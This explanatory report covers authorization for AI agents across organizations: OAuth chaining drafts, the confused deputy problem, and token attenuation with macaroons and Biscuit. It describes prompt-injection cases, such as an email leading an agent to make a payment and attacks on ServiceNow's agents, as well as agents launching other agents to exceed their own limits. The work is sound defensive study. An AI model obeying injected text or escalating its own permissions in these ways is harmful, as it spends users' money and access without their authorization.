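The case file gives the van's plate number, and the assistant now needs sightings from the city's database. The county's authorization server can't issue a token for that database by itself, because the city runs its own server and decides which tokens to accept. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the standards body responsible for OAuth, is working on several ways to grant access between organizations that run separate authorization servers.

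The most advanced is the work of Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*. For the stolen van, the process would work as follows:

1. The county's agent finds the address of the city's authorization server.
2. The agent sends its current token to the county's authorization server and asks for a grant it can use with the city.
3. The county's server returns a signed grant addressed to the city's server.
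4. The agent presents the grant to the city's server.
5. The city's server checks the county's signature and issues its own access token.
6. The agent uses that token to search the sightings.

This would give the city much more control than it has when the assistant logs in with the county's password. The city could set its own scope for each token and ask for the analyst's identity and the agent's name. The city's server must refuse the request if it can't identify the person the grant is about. Schwenkschuster and colleagues also recommend addressing each grant to a single server, so that the city's server couldn't present the county's grant to a third organization.

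The city would still depend on the county for its information. The two have to establish trust beforehand, typically by having the city accept the key the county uses to sign its grants. The county's server can add, remove or change claims before it signs. Surapani and colleagues list other unsolved problems, including how to translate one organization's permissions into another's and whose evidence should settle who was responsible for any harm. If the analyst were running the search as a favour for a federal contact, the grant would correctly name her but not the contact.

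*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) applies the same idea to applications that share an identity provider, the service that signs users in. An application asks the identity provider for a grant and presents it to another application's authorization server. That server still decides what access to give, but the user doesn't have to approve the connection on a separate screen. This suits a company whose staff sign in to many cloud services through one provider, but neighbouring police forces may not share a provider.

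Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes an optional MCP extension, based on this grant, that lets an organization's IT or security staff control access to MCP servers in one place, so employees no longer authorize each one themselves. InfoQ (2026) reports that repeated approval requests had been a major complaint in large organizations. Central control could also have helped in a case like Vercel's, where an employee's connection to an outside AI product gave an attacker a way in. But an employee's assistant may then connect to services she has never thought about, so a careless central approval affects the whole staff at once.

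According to WorkOS's *Inside the ID-JAG* (2026), the MCP extension became stable in June 2026, with Okta as the first supported identity provider and Anthropic among the companies that adopted it. These companies did not wait for the IETF to finish the grant that the extension relies on, which was still a working draft in October.

Other proposals deal with the parts of the chain that these two leave out. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, would standardize how tokens describe agents acting for users across organizations. McGuinness (2026), in *Identity Continuation Assertion for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, covers requests that move on to another service after the user has left, as they might in an overnight search. The IETF's documents had reached very different stages by late 2026:

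| Document | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange (Jones and colleagues) | Trading one token for another | Published standard |
| Identity chaining (Schwenkschuster and colleagues) | Access across organizations | Approved; waiting for final editing in October |
| Identity assertion grant (Parecki and colleagues) | Access through a shared identity provider | Working-group draft; version of 21 May still the latest in October |
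| Actor chains (Prasad and colleagues) | Preserving and checking the list of actors | Individual proposal; June version expires 17 December |
| Actor profile (McGuinness) | Common description of agents acting for users | Individual proposal; April version expired 1 November |
| Identity continuation (McGuinness) | Onward requests after the user has left | Individual proposal; August version expires 4 February 2027 |

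An individual proposal doesn't have the IETF's endorsement. IETF drafts expire after six months unless someone updates or replaces them, so an expiry date doesn't mean the IETF has rejected the idea. The methods in the table for passing a token from one organization to another are nearly complete, but those for checking which agents handled the request are still early proposals.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced, gives agents from different organizations a standard way to find each other, describe what they can do and exchange tasks. An agent can publish a signed card that helps others confirm its stated identity and abilities. According to the O'Reilly article, neither the card nor the protocol shows whether a particular action properly follows from an earlier instruction. A city agent could use A2A to receive a request from the county's agent, but it would need other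 evidence that the analyst had authorized the request.

In February 2026, NIST published a concept paper for a possible project on identity and authorization for software and AI agents, and invited comments on how existing standards might apply. The paper set no requirements for agents or the organizations that run them.

How much these standards can help depends on the relationship between the organizations. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish systems under one organization's control, systems whose members have agreed on common rules, and open environments with no central authority. The county can require token exchange for its own agents, and it can agree with the city on whose signatures to accept. If the county's assistant deals with an unknown agent on the open internet, there may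 be no such agreement, and the city's server would then have no reason to trust a grant from that agent's operator.

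## Confused deputies: agents that act for the wrong party

A program with a valid credential can still act for the wrong party. This is called the confused deputy problem, after Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*. The article describes an accident roughly eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute. The compiler recorded statistics about its own use in a file called STAT, in a system directory called SYSX, so the staff had given the compiler permission to write to files in that directory. Users could also ask for debugging information and name the file it should be written to.

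The company's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called BILL. One user learned the name and entered it as the destination for the debugging information. The compiler sent the operating system a request to open BILL. Because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, the operating system opened the file, and the debugging information overwrote the billing records.

| File | Who chose it | Whose permission should have applied | Whose permission the system used |
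|---|---|---|---|
| STAT | The compiler's developers | The compiler's | The compiler's |
| BILL | The user | The user's | The compiler's |

Checking identity did not help, because the operating system had identified the compiler correctly but could not distinguish between the compiler's two jobs. Hardy considers making the compiler check file names itself, but finds a problem with each version. Banning other directories would remove a useful feature, banning SYSX would block people with legitimate access to it, and banning only BILL would leave other sensitive files exposed. The code was correct when written and became wrong only when someone gave the compiler permission for SYSX. To foresee the accident, that person would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

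The intersection rule would have saved the billing records, because the user had no permission for BILL. But ordinary users weren't meant to write to STAT either, so the rule would also have stopped the compiler from recording its statistics. Tymshare instead added a command that let the compiler choose whose permission to use for each file. This protected BILL, but some programs needed more than two sources of permission, and the command didn't cover permissions for anything but files. When Hardy last counted, the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

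A capability is an unforgeable ticket that a program presents with a request. Each ticket both identifies a file and authorizes writing to it, so the compiler doesn't have to choose which permission to use and can't use the wrong one by accident. The compiler holds a ticket for STAT, and the user gives it another for the debugging file. The user has no ticket for BILL, so they can't send debugging output there by typing its name. A set of lecture slides, also called *The Confused Deputy*, shows how to do this on an ordinary system, with a launcher program that opens the debugging file for the compiler, much as the shell opens files for `cat`.

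Hardy worked for a company that made a capability-based operating system, so he had a stake in the argument. He warns that adding capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes brings more of the disadvantages of both than the advantages. That warning applies to most of today's web services, which combine tokens with access lists.

### When a vendor serves many customers

A similar mix-up can happen between businesses when one vendor has access to many customers' cloud accounts. AWS's *The confused deputy problem*, a guide from Amazon's cloud computing business, uses the example of Example Corp, which monitors its customers' spending on AWS. Each customer creates a role, which is a set of permissions in its own account that Example Corp can take on temporarily. The trouble starts when two customers give the same role:

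1. Customer A creates a role that trusts Example Corp, and gives Example Corp the role's address.
2. Customer B also signs up. B has learned or guessed the address of A's role, which isn't secret, and enters it as its own.
3. B asks Example Corp to examine "its" account.
4. Example Corp uses A's role. AWS allows this because the role trusts Example Corp, and B can now get at A's data.

AWS recommends an external ID to prevent this. Example Corp assigns A the number 12345 and B the number 67890. Whenever it uses a role, it sends the number of the customer who made the request. A sets its role to accept only 12345, so when B asks for access to A's account, Example Corp sends 67890 and AWS refuses. Example Corp has to assign the numbers itself, because otherwise B could choose A's. Knowing A's number doesn't help B, because B can't change which number Example Corp sends.

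The protection depends on both companies setting it up properly. AWS advises vendors to check whether they can use a new customer's role without the correct ID and, if they can, not to store the role's address until the customer has fixed the setting. FireMon's *Advanced Techniques for Defending AWS ExternalID and Cross-Account AssumeRole Access* reports that the security company Praetorian examined 90 vendors and found that 37% had not implemented the external ID correctly. That survey is several years old, so the proportion may have changed.

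AWS's own services can cause the same problem. CloudTrail, which records activity in an AWS account, can save its logs to storage that belongs to another account. If the storage's owner lets CloudTrail write there without conditions, anyone who knows the storage's name can have CloudTrail write logs to it. AWS therefore labels each request with the account CloudTrail is acting for, so the owner can accept only requests made for accounts it expects.

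Security products can become confused deputies too. Hartman's article for the training organization SANS, *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, describes a flaw in Microsoft Defender for Cloud. Customers give this service extensive access to their cloud accounts so that it can scan them for weaknesses. In February 2024, two SANS instructors, Brandon Evans and Eric Johnson, reported that under certain conditions the service could disclose one customer's security findings to unauthorized outsiders. Microsoft rated the flaw Critical and paid a bounty.

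Hartman, who has proposed a credential broker for AI agents, also discusses a March 2026 attack on LiteLLM. Thousands of companies use this program to send requests to language models, and it stores their keys for many AI services. The attackers took keys, cloud credentials and database passwords affecting an estimated 500,000 corporate identities. This was closer to the theft of Drift's tokens than to Hardy's accident, because the attackers could use the stolen credentials themselves and didn't need LiteLLM to act for them.

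### How a message can borrow an agent's authority

An AI agent can make the same mistake as the compiler. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, an employee with no access to the personnel database asks an assistant for everyone's salaries, and the assistant uses its own access to answer. As with the county's junior analysts, the remedy is that the assistant should use the employee's permissions.

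The harder case is one in which the user asks for nothing improper. Surapani and colleagues trace an example through six steps:

1. A user asks an orchestrating agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. The job only involves reading.
2. The agent opens a message that contains text from an outsider.
3. The text asks for something else, such as a payment.
4. The orchestrating agent passes this request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the job was read-only.
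5. The payment service receives a valid credential and makes the payment.
6. The service knows which program called it, but can't tell that an email prompted the call.

The outsider is in the position of Hardy's user. He chooses who gets the money, and the finance sub-agent supplies the permission. He only has to send an email, though, while Hardy's user had to run the compiler. The outcome is also less predictable, because a language model may act on the text in one run and ignore it in the next.

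Using the user's permissions would not necessarily prevent the payment. If she is a finance manager who can pay invoices, and both agents can too, the intersection of their permissions will include payment. The payment is wrong because she asked only for a summary, and the orchestrating agent dropped that limit in step 4.

Surapani and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection as a way around authorization. In their view, the damage depends on what the agent can do when it reads the injected text, not on how clever the text is. An agent that can only read and summarise might produce a misleading summary, but the same text could cost money if the agent can also make payments. Stored memory makes the damage harder to predict, because an agent may save hostile text during a harmless job and act on it weeks later, with whatever permissions it has by then.

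Reid and colleagues describe two ways an agent can use another agent to get around its own limits. It can ask an agent that has the permission it lacks, and that agent may assume the request is authorized. Language models are prone to this assumption because their developers generally don't train them to question the authority of whoever is prompting them. If the system lets agents start other agents, the first agent can also configure and launch a new one to do what it can't do itself.

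Suppose the orchestrating agent can't make payments, but it can launch finance agents, and the company gives every finance agent payment rights. The orchestrating agent can then effectively make payments by launching a finance agent, but a review of its own permissions would not reveal this. The take-grant model prevents this problem because a new subject has only the rights that others pass to it. A company that gives new agents a standard set of permissions loses that safeguard.

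### Flaws in products on sale

In November 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported a weakness of this kind in Now Assist, a set of agents from the business software company ServiceNow. By default, the agents were on the same team and could find and call on each other. The security company AppOmni showed that text in a record could lead a harmless agent to call on a more powerful one, which could then copy or change records or send emails. The attack worked even with ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection switched on.

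By default, the agents used the permissions of the person who had started them, not those of whoever had written the text. That would have solved the problem in the salary example. Here, when an administrator asked an agent to read a junior employee's text, the agent could follow instructions in it using the administrator's permissions.

ServiceNow replied that the system was working as intended, and updated its documentation to explain the risk more clearly. The reply is accurate in a narrow sense, since AppOmni also attributed the behaviour to the default settings, not a bug in the AI. Tymshare's operating system had also followed its rules. Customers can reduce the risk by putting agents with different duties on separate teams and requiring supervision of the powerful ones.

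In July 2026, four research teams disclosed related attacks on other AI agents within ten days, including one on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, and one that used poisoned memory. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) attributes all four to the same flaw. Injected text can also come from a legitimate business. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud had been sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions, as part of its measures against abuse. The company says it will stop.

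### Who may cause an action

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, from March 2026, defines a confused deputy as an agent that uses its own permission to reach something the user may not access. Read literally, that definition would include many legitimate services that do things their customers can't do themselves. For example, a shopper has no right to move money between banks, but she can ask a payment service to do it.

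Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, published in July, starts from a similar definition and then refines it. The refined test is whether the requester was entitled to *cause* this action on this target, even if she could not perform it herself. Gallo uses C₀ for the set of actions, each paired with a resource, that the requester is entitled to cause in a particular job. She may choose to include only some of what she could authorize. As with intersection, later steps can only keep or reduce the set:

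C₀ ⊇ C₁ ⊇ C₂ ⊇ … ⊇ Cₙ

A deputy is confused if a request leads it to perform an action on a target that the request specified, and that action and target are not in C₀. The two definitions give different answers in several cases:

| Action | March definition: could the user do it directly? | July definition: was the requester entitled to cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler records its statistics in STAT | No, so confused | Not part of the request; the compiler's own work |
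| Compiler writes debugging information to BILL | No, so confused | No, so confused |
| Payment service moves money from the shopper's account | No, so confused | Yes, so legitimate |
| Payment service moves money from a stranger's account at her request | No, so confused | No, so confused |
| Email triggers a payment when a finance manager has asked only for a summary | Yes, so not confused | No, so confused |

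The July definition fits ordinary judgement better in the first, third and last rows. But it needs more information, because someone has to record what each requester is allowed to cause and what she asked for this time.

Gallo's definition is harder to apply to an officer who runs a search for another agency. She may know exactly whom she is helping, so "confused" is an odd word for her, but the definition doesn't require deception. Suppose a federal agent asks an officer in Washington state to look up a plate. If the search is for immigration enforcement, state law forbids the officer to help, so the agent isn't entitled to have her run it. If it is for a trafficking case, he may be entitled, depending on the law and the agreement with the agency that owns the cameras. The officer would use the same account and enter the same plate for both searches, so only their purpose would distinguish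 them.

She could also avoid the question by recording the search as her own. Gallo acknowledges that a program under an attacker's influence could similarly treat an action someone else requested as one it had started itself. The proposal leaves detecting such cases to future work.

Gallo also proves that a service can't apply the test by checking the credential alone. Suppose the finance sub-agent makes the same payment twice with the same credential, once because the manager ordered it and once because of the email. A service that checks only whether the credential permits the payment must treat both requests alike, so it will either refuse the manager or pay the outsider. To tell them apart, the service needs information about where each request came from. AWS's external ID is a simple example, because it identifies the customer behind each of Example Corp's requests. Token exchange can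 carry a user's name for the same purpose, though the name alone would not show that the manager had asked only for a summary.

The only other solution the proof allows is to give agents no permissions beyond those that come with the request. Gallo considers this impractical because services legitimately need some permissions of their own, as the compiler did for its statistics.

### Whether better models are enough

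If models reliably ignored instructions from people with no right to give them, the payment service would rarely receive a request like the one in the invoice example. The newest models have come much closer to ignoring such instructions reliably. Attacks on Anthropic's Opus 5 while it used a web browser failed in all 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The rate was 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8 and 2.6% for Mythos 5, whose result on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark Anthropic had described as the best so far.

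A model can also check for things that are hard to write as rules. For example, it might flag an invoice for goods the company never buys, even if the supplier and the amount are both acceptable.

However, results depend heavily on the setting. In February 2026 VentureBeat reported that 200 attacks on Opus 4.6 had all failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. Later models resist attacks better, but attackers can still keep trying. If Gray Swan's test is representative, someone who made 15 attempts on each of 1,000 agents running Opus 5 would succeed against about 20 of them.

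Many agents also run on cheaper models. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) summarizes a test of how often 27 models attempted an unauthorized action when an attacker presented it as part of the user's task. The average was 18.9% for the 15 flagship models and 60.3% for the 12 cheaper ones. Individual models ranged from 0% for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for GPT-4o mini. The paper assumes that companies use the cheaper models for high-volume work, but it has no data on which models they use. Still, a flagship model's score is a poor guide to how an agent built on a cheaper model will behave.

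Training agents on more attacks may not protect them from hijacking. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that such training left agents easier to hijack, and that a larger collection of attacks may repeat the same one.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection may never go away. In SQL injection, an older attack, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the text and the command separately. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from everything before it. David C therefore calls these models "inherently confusable" and recommends using ordinary software to limit what they can do.

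One rule, from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model reading a text should have only the privileges of the person who wrote it. Under this rule, an agent that had read an outsider's email could not make a payment. The same would apply to a genuine supplier's emailed invoice, so a person or program that had not read the email would need to approve the payment.

Surapani and colleagues see a well-trained model as a useful first filter. They want separate software to make the final decision because nobody can verify a model against every possible attack, and because a model's refusal doesn't leave an auditable record of a policy decision.

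Many developers would have to add that software themselves. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let developers limit which tools an agent can use. None checks by default whether the agent may use a tool with the specific values it chose, such as the recipient of a payment. They can confirm that an account number has the right format without checking that it belongs to an approved recipient.

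Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated this with a simulated shop, using a fixed output in place of a compromised model. The output was a request to replace the shop's payout account with an attacker's. LangChain's default code made the change. ScopeGate, a program Mellafe Zuvic wrote, refused the same request because the new account wasn't on a list that the shop's operator had approved. The model can't edit the list, so persuading the model doesn't help the attacker.

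ScopeGate also blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get past it and all 29 unauthorized requests from an AI attacker that learned from each refusal. It allowed all ten legitimate requests in another test, but ten is too few to show that it rarely obstructs real work. A program that wrongly refused a quarter of legitimate requests would still pass that test about one time in eighteen. An earlier version accepted a payment whose amount was not a valid number, so software outside the model can also have bugs.

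Strict rules also block some legitimate requests, according to *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026). Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The agent should process the refund if the claim is true, but if it is false, the email is an attack. An agent that ignores all such claims will reject some genuine approvals, and one that believes them will pay some attackers. The paper argues informally that no fixed policy can avoid both errors.

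The researchers also found that training a model to resist prompt injection can backfire. When a user had asked only for a summary, an email assistant based on Meta's Llama 3.3 sent an unauthorized reply to about half of the test emails. A version trained to resist prompt injection did so for more than 85%. These results come from one older model, so they may not apply to the latest ones.

The argument about approvals assumes that the agent can't check whether a claimed approval is real. If the company keeps approvals in a system that outsiders can't change, separate software can look up the approval before paying. It can then accept genuine approvals and reject false ones without judging how convincing the email is. This is a strong reason to put payments, deletions and external messages behind such checks, even with a very good model. Models still have to handle claims that aren't recorded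 anywhere.

The county could use similar checks for its plate-search assistant. Software outside the model could block searches for any plate not in an open case file, and could send results only to approved addresses. The member of the public who used a tip to ask for a neighbour's movements would get nothing, however the assistant interpreted the tip. An officer with a genuine tip about a new car would have to open a case first. If a hostile tip named a car already in an open case file, the assistant could still run an unnecessary search, but the results would stay with the county.

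## Narrowing access at each step

The county's software can block only searches that pass through it. So when the assistant hands part of a job to another agent, perhaps one that the vendor runs, the access it passes on must include the limits. Attenuation means passing on a grant only in narrower form.

### The rule and what it can limit

Think of a scope as the set of requests it allows. If Sₙ is the scope at step n of a delegation chain, the rule for the next step is:

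Sₙ₊₁ ⊆ Sₙ

The next agent can make only requests that the current agent can make. This applies at every step, so nobody further down the chain can exceed the first scope. A simple way to follow this rule is to let each party add conditions but never remove any. For example, if a request must already name a particular plate, also requiring it to arrive before 6 p.m. can exclude some requests but can't allow new ones.

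Passing on the whole scope also satisfies the rule, because every set is a subset of itself. Attenuation stops access from growing, but somebody still has to decide to shrink it. In the search for the stolen van, the county could narrow six things:

| Limit | Example | Can software check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Search, but not export | Yes, from the request |
| Resource | One plate | Yes, from the request |
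| Time | Until 6 p.m. today | Yes, by the city's clock |
| Number of uses | Five searches | Yes, but the city has to keep a count that covers every copy of the token |
| Recipient | Only the search agent may use the token, and only the analyst may see the results | The first part, if the agent can prove its identity; the second, only while the results stay inside software that enforces it |
| Purpose | Only to find the van | No; software can check that a case is open, but not why someone is searching |

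The city can also limit how much information it returns. Surapani and colleagues propose applying least privilege to tool output, so that the model receives only the output it needs, with sensitive fields removed. For the van, the city might return only the latest sighting instead of a month of sightings.

### How a macaroon works

With token exchange, an agent has to ask an authorization server for a narrower token. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token that its holder can narrow without contacting anyone. The holder adds conditions, called caveats, and the service that issued the token checks them all when a request arrives.

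Macaroons use a function called HMAC, which combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code. Only someone with the key can compute the code for a message, and the code doesn't reveal the key. In a macaroon, the code for each message becomes the key for the next one.

Suppose the city has a secret key, K, and the county's agents need to find the van:

1. The city makes up a random identifier, `id`, and uses K to compute its code, s0. It gives the orchestrating agent a token containing `id` and s0, which allows any search of the sightings.
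2. The orchestrating agent adds a condition that limits the token to the van's plate. It uses s0 as the key to compute a new code, s1, and sends the sub-agent the identifier, the condition and s1. It keeps s0 to itself.
3. The sub-agent hands the search to a tool that the vendor runs. It adds a time limit, uses s1 to compute s2, and sends the tool everything except s1.

```
Token 1   id                                     s0 = HMAC(K,  id)
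Token 2   id, plate == 7ABC123                   s1 = HMAC(s0, "plate == 7ABC123")
Token 3   id, plate == 7ABC123, time < 18:00     s2 = HMAC(s1, "time < 18:00")
```

When the tool presents the third token, the city starts from K and recomputes all three codes. If the last code matches s2, nobody has altered the list of conditions, and the city then checks each condition against the request.

The tool can't remove the time limit without s1, which it never received and can't work out from s2. Changing the plate would produce the wrong code. The tool could add another condition, because that requires only s2, but adding a second plate would make the token useless, since no request can match both. A request must meet every condition, so if a token has several expiry times, the earliest one applies (Madden, 2024).

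The conditions restrain only whoever receives the token. The orchestrating agent that added them still has the first token, so if a hostile tip hijacks that agent, it can search for any plate. Noyan (2026) argues in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* that nobody should trust a language model to narrow its own credentials, even though older capability systems trusted their programs to do so. In Noyan's design, separate software sets the agent's permissions before the job begins.

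### Conditions that someone else checks

The city can check a plate or a time, but it can't see whether the county's case on the van is still open. For this, a macaroon can include a condition that a third party must confirm. The orchestrating agent adds a condition naming the county's case system, along with two encrypted copies of a new key. The case system can open one copy, and the city can open the other.

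Before searching, the sub-agent asks the case system to confirm that the case is open. If it is, the case system uses its copy of the key to create a second macaroon, which may last only seconds. The sub-agent sends both macaroons to the city, which opens its own copy of the key and uses it to check the second macaroon.

The city doesn't need an existing relationship with the case system. It doesn't even have to know what the system checked, which protects privacy when, for example, someone shares a photograph with members of a private group. In policing, the city might prefer to know, but it is no worse off if the county chooses a poor check, because the extra condition can only reduce what the token allows.

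Checking a macaroon requires K, and anyone with K can create tokens without any conditions. This is a drawback when several organizations are involved, because the city can't let the county's software check the city's tokens without also letting it issue them. Madden also points out that macaroons have no formal standard, and that few people like the software library that serves as one in practice.

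### What Biscuit changes

Biscuit is a newer token based on the same idea of adding conditions, but it uses public-key signatures. The issuer signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but not create one. The county could check the city's tokens before forwarding them, and several city departments could check them without sharing a secret.

A Biscuit token consists of blocks. The first sets out the holder's rights, and later ones add restrictions. Each block contains the public key that will verify the next block, and the token comes with the private key that matches the last block's public key. To narrow the token, the holder signs a new block with that private key, discards the key, and passes on the token with a new private key for the following block. The recipient can't remove the new restriction without the discarded key.

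The conditions themselves are also easier to share. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) explains that a macaroon's condition is just a string of bytes, so each service has to design its own way of writing and testing them. Biscuit has a common logic language based on Datalog, in which the plate condition might read:

```
check if operation("search"), resource("7ABC123");
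```

A holder might try to use a language this flexible to add extra rights to a token. In an example from the Biscuit specification, a token's first block grants a right to read `file1`, and the holder adds a second block to claim a right to read `file2`. The service ignores that claim because, by default, its own rules use only the facts in the first block and those the service supplies.

A holder can also seal a Biscuit so that nobody can add more blocks, but anyone who has the sealed token can still copy it and pass it on unchanged. The tokens are small enough for routine use. In the Biscuit library's documentation, a token with four rights takes up 249 bytes, or 385 after the holder restricts it to reading one file. The Eclipse Foundation, which supports open-source software, now hosts the project.

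### Checking the chain at the time of use

The conditions in a token don't change after someone issues it. If the county moves the analyst to another department, her agent's token may keep working until it expires. *Overlaying Governance*, from June 2026, instead stores each delegation as a relation in a graph, and the system checks the graph every time an agent tries to act.

In one example, Bob lets an agent act for him for an hour. The system records that delegation, along with a session showing that the agent is working within the engineering department. When the agent tries to open a folder, the system checks that:

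- Bob himself may view the folder.
- An unexpired chain of delegations leads from Bob to the agent.
- The agent has an active session in a part of the organization that covers the folder.

If the hour runs out or someone ends the session, the next check fails. The agent may still have a token that proves its identity, but its access depends on the current graph.

The paper proves that no agent can gain access unless all three conditions hold, and that adding agents leaves people's own access unchanged. It doesn't prove that each agent's scope is a subset of the previous agent's. An agent can never reach a folder that Bob can't, but a sub-agent working in a wider part of the organization might reach a folder that the agent above it can't. The paper leaves it to each organization to define which scopes are narrower.

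In another example, Alice's planning agent lets one agent read documents and another change code. A design document contains a hidden instruction to publish the code. The reading agent can't publish it because its delegation covers only documents. But if it repeats the instruction to the planner, and the planner passes it to the coding agent, the graph will show a valid chain back to Alice. The same weakness let an email trigger a payment in the earlier example.

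Checking the graph each time takes little time. In tests on artificial data resembling Google Drive and Slack, with up to 1,200 users and nearly 800,000 relations, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds. The average check took up to 2.2 times as long as it did without agents, because a few checks on the larger graphs were slow. The chains had at most two delegations after the user's own, so longer ones might take more time.

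| | Macaroon | Biscuit | Relation graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the limits are | In the token | In the token | In a central system |
| Who can narrow access | Any holder | Any holder, unless the token is sealed | Whoever can write to the graph |
| Who can check it | The service with the secret key | Anyone with the issuer's public key | The central system |
| What it guarantees | Each new token is no wider than the last | Each new token is no wider than the last | No agent exceeds the user's permissions |

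The graph suits a single organization, where every agent can reach the same central system. The city and the county don't share a central system, but the county could manage its own agents with a graph and give them macaroons or Biscuits for searching the city's database.

### A test of what agent frameworks provide

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, August 2026) examines whether popular frameworks for building agents would limit the damage if an attacker took complete control of an agent's model. It considers four threats: an agent misusing a legitimate permission, a thief reusing a stolen token, an injected instruction gaining extra permissions, and a compromised sub-agent with more access than its task needs.

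They first built a simple system to represent common practice. It gave the main agent one broad credential, which the agent passed unchanged to every sub-agent and tool, and it left the model to decide which actions were acceptable. All four attacks succeeded, which was inevitable because the system had no control outside the model.

The results for real software are more informative, though the researchers used a different method for each type:

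| | How they examined it | Valid permission misused | Stolen token | Extra permissions | Compromised sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Ran it with a scripted agent | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented |
| CrewAI | Inspected its code | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented |
| AutoGen | Inspected its code | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented |
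| MCP | Read its specification | Not prevented | Partly prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented |

The scripted agent was a fixed program that stood in for the model, so the researchers could test whether LangGraph would stop a forbidden tool call without tricking a model into making one. The test therefore shows what a hijacked agent could do, but not how often attackers succeed in hijacking one.

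LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the study's eight requirements by default. The requirements include narrowing access at each step, tying a token to one agent, and making decisions outside the model. None of the three is presented as an authorization system, and developers can add their own controls. The LangGraph result agrees with Mellafe Zuvic's separate review of LangGraph's code. MCP did better because each of its tokens works at only one server and can be short-lived.

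Some of the paper's ratings depend on judgement. It rates MCP twice, once as a framework and once as a standard. The first rating gives MCP partial credit for changing keys and for revocation but none for audit records, while the second gives it partial credit only for audit records.

Dantuluri and Sundi then wrote a broker, a program of about 160 lines that every call from an agent to a tool must pass through. Whenever one agent delegates to another, the broker issues a new short-lived token that has narrower access and is tied to the receiving agent. The broker stopped all four attacks and another 11 aimed at its own design, and it rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. As the researchers expected, a stolen token did work when the attacker could also present the victim agent's identity.

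The paper reports 2,000 simulated delegations in an artificial system with 8,100 possible actions. With the shared credential, a compromised sub-agent could carry out all 8,100 every time. With the broker, it could carry out only the actions its task required, an average of 1.5.

The size of that reduction depends on how many actions the researchers gave the system. With 81,000 actions, the broker would have looked ten times better without working any differently. The researchers acknowledge this, and put more weight on the finding that the sub-agent's reach depended on its task, not on the size of the system. But the simulation assumed that someone had worked out exactly which actions each task needed, so it couldn't test whether people or software get this right, or how much legitimate work fails when they don't. The simulation didn't use a live model, and the researchers haven't yet added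 the broker to any of the frameworks.

They also have a commercial interest, since they work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. They haven't released the broker's code, so others can't repeat the tests directly. The finding about the frameworks is easier to check, because anyone can inspect the named versions. The broker's speed also seems believable. Each decision took about 2.6 millionths of a second, far less time than a model needs to respond.

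### How much access agents have, and how much they need

Measurements suggest that excess access is common. *SkillScope* (2026) examined skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people add to agents. It found thousands that did more than their tasks required, including 2,211 in the largest category. The problem came mainly from the written instructions rather than the code.

Many servers also don't check access properly. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Dantuluri and Sundi add that the same study covered 7,973 live servers, over 40% of which offered tools with no authentication. Narrowing a token doesn't limit access to those tools, because they can be used without one.

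Agents can also choose more powerful tools than they need. *OverAct* (2026) measures this by dividing the number of tools an agent called by the minimum number the task required. An agent can score 1 and still have called the wrong tool, so the score has to be read alongside the share of required tools the agent used.

Labels showing each tool's privilege can help agents choose less powerful tools. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) added a note to each tool's description, marking it as read, write or administer and giving it a cost from 1 to 10. Models then chose over-powerful tools less often, while irrelevant notes in the same format had no such effect. Combined with an instruction to use the least privilege, the labels raised the share of tasks that agents completed without a risky tool by up to 32.4 percentage points. The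 labels are easy to add, but the model can still ignore them.

Even a careful developer may not be able to identify the smallest sufficient grant. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) compares the permissions that Google and Microsoft publish for their services. To read details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, a program can use either of two grants. One covers 286 operations, including some that change data. The other is Google's read-only grant, but it covers 565 operations. Neither is a subset of the other, so the attenuation rule can't rank them, and an agent holding the first couldn't pass on the second, even if broader read access were safer than write access.

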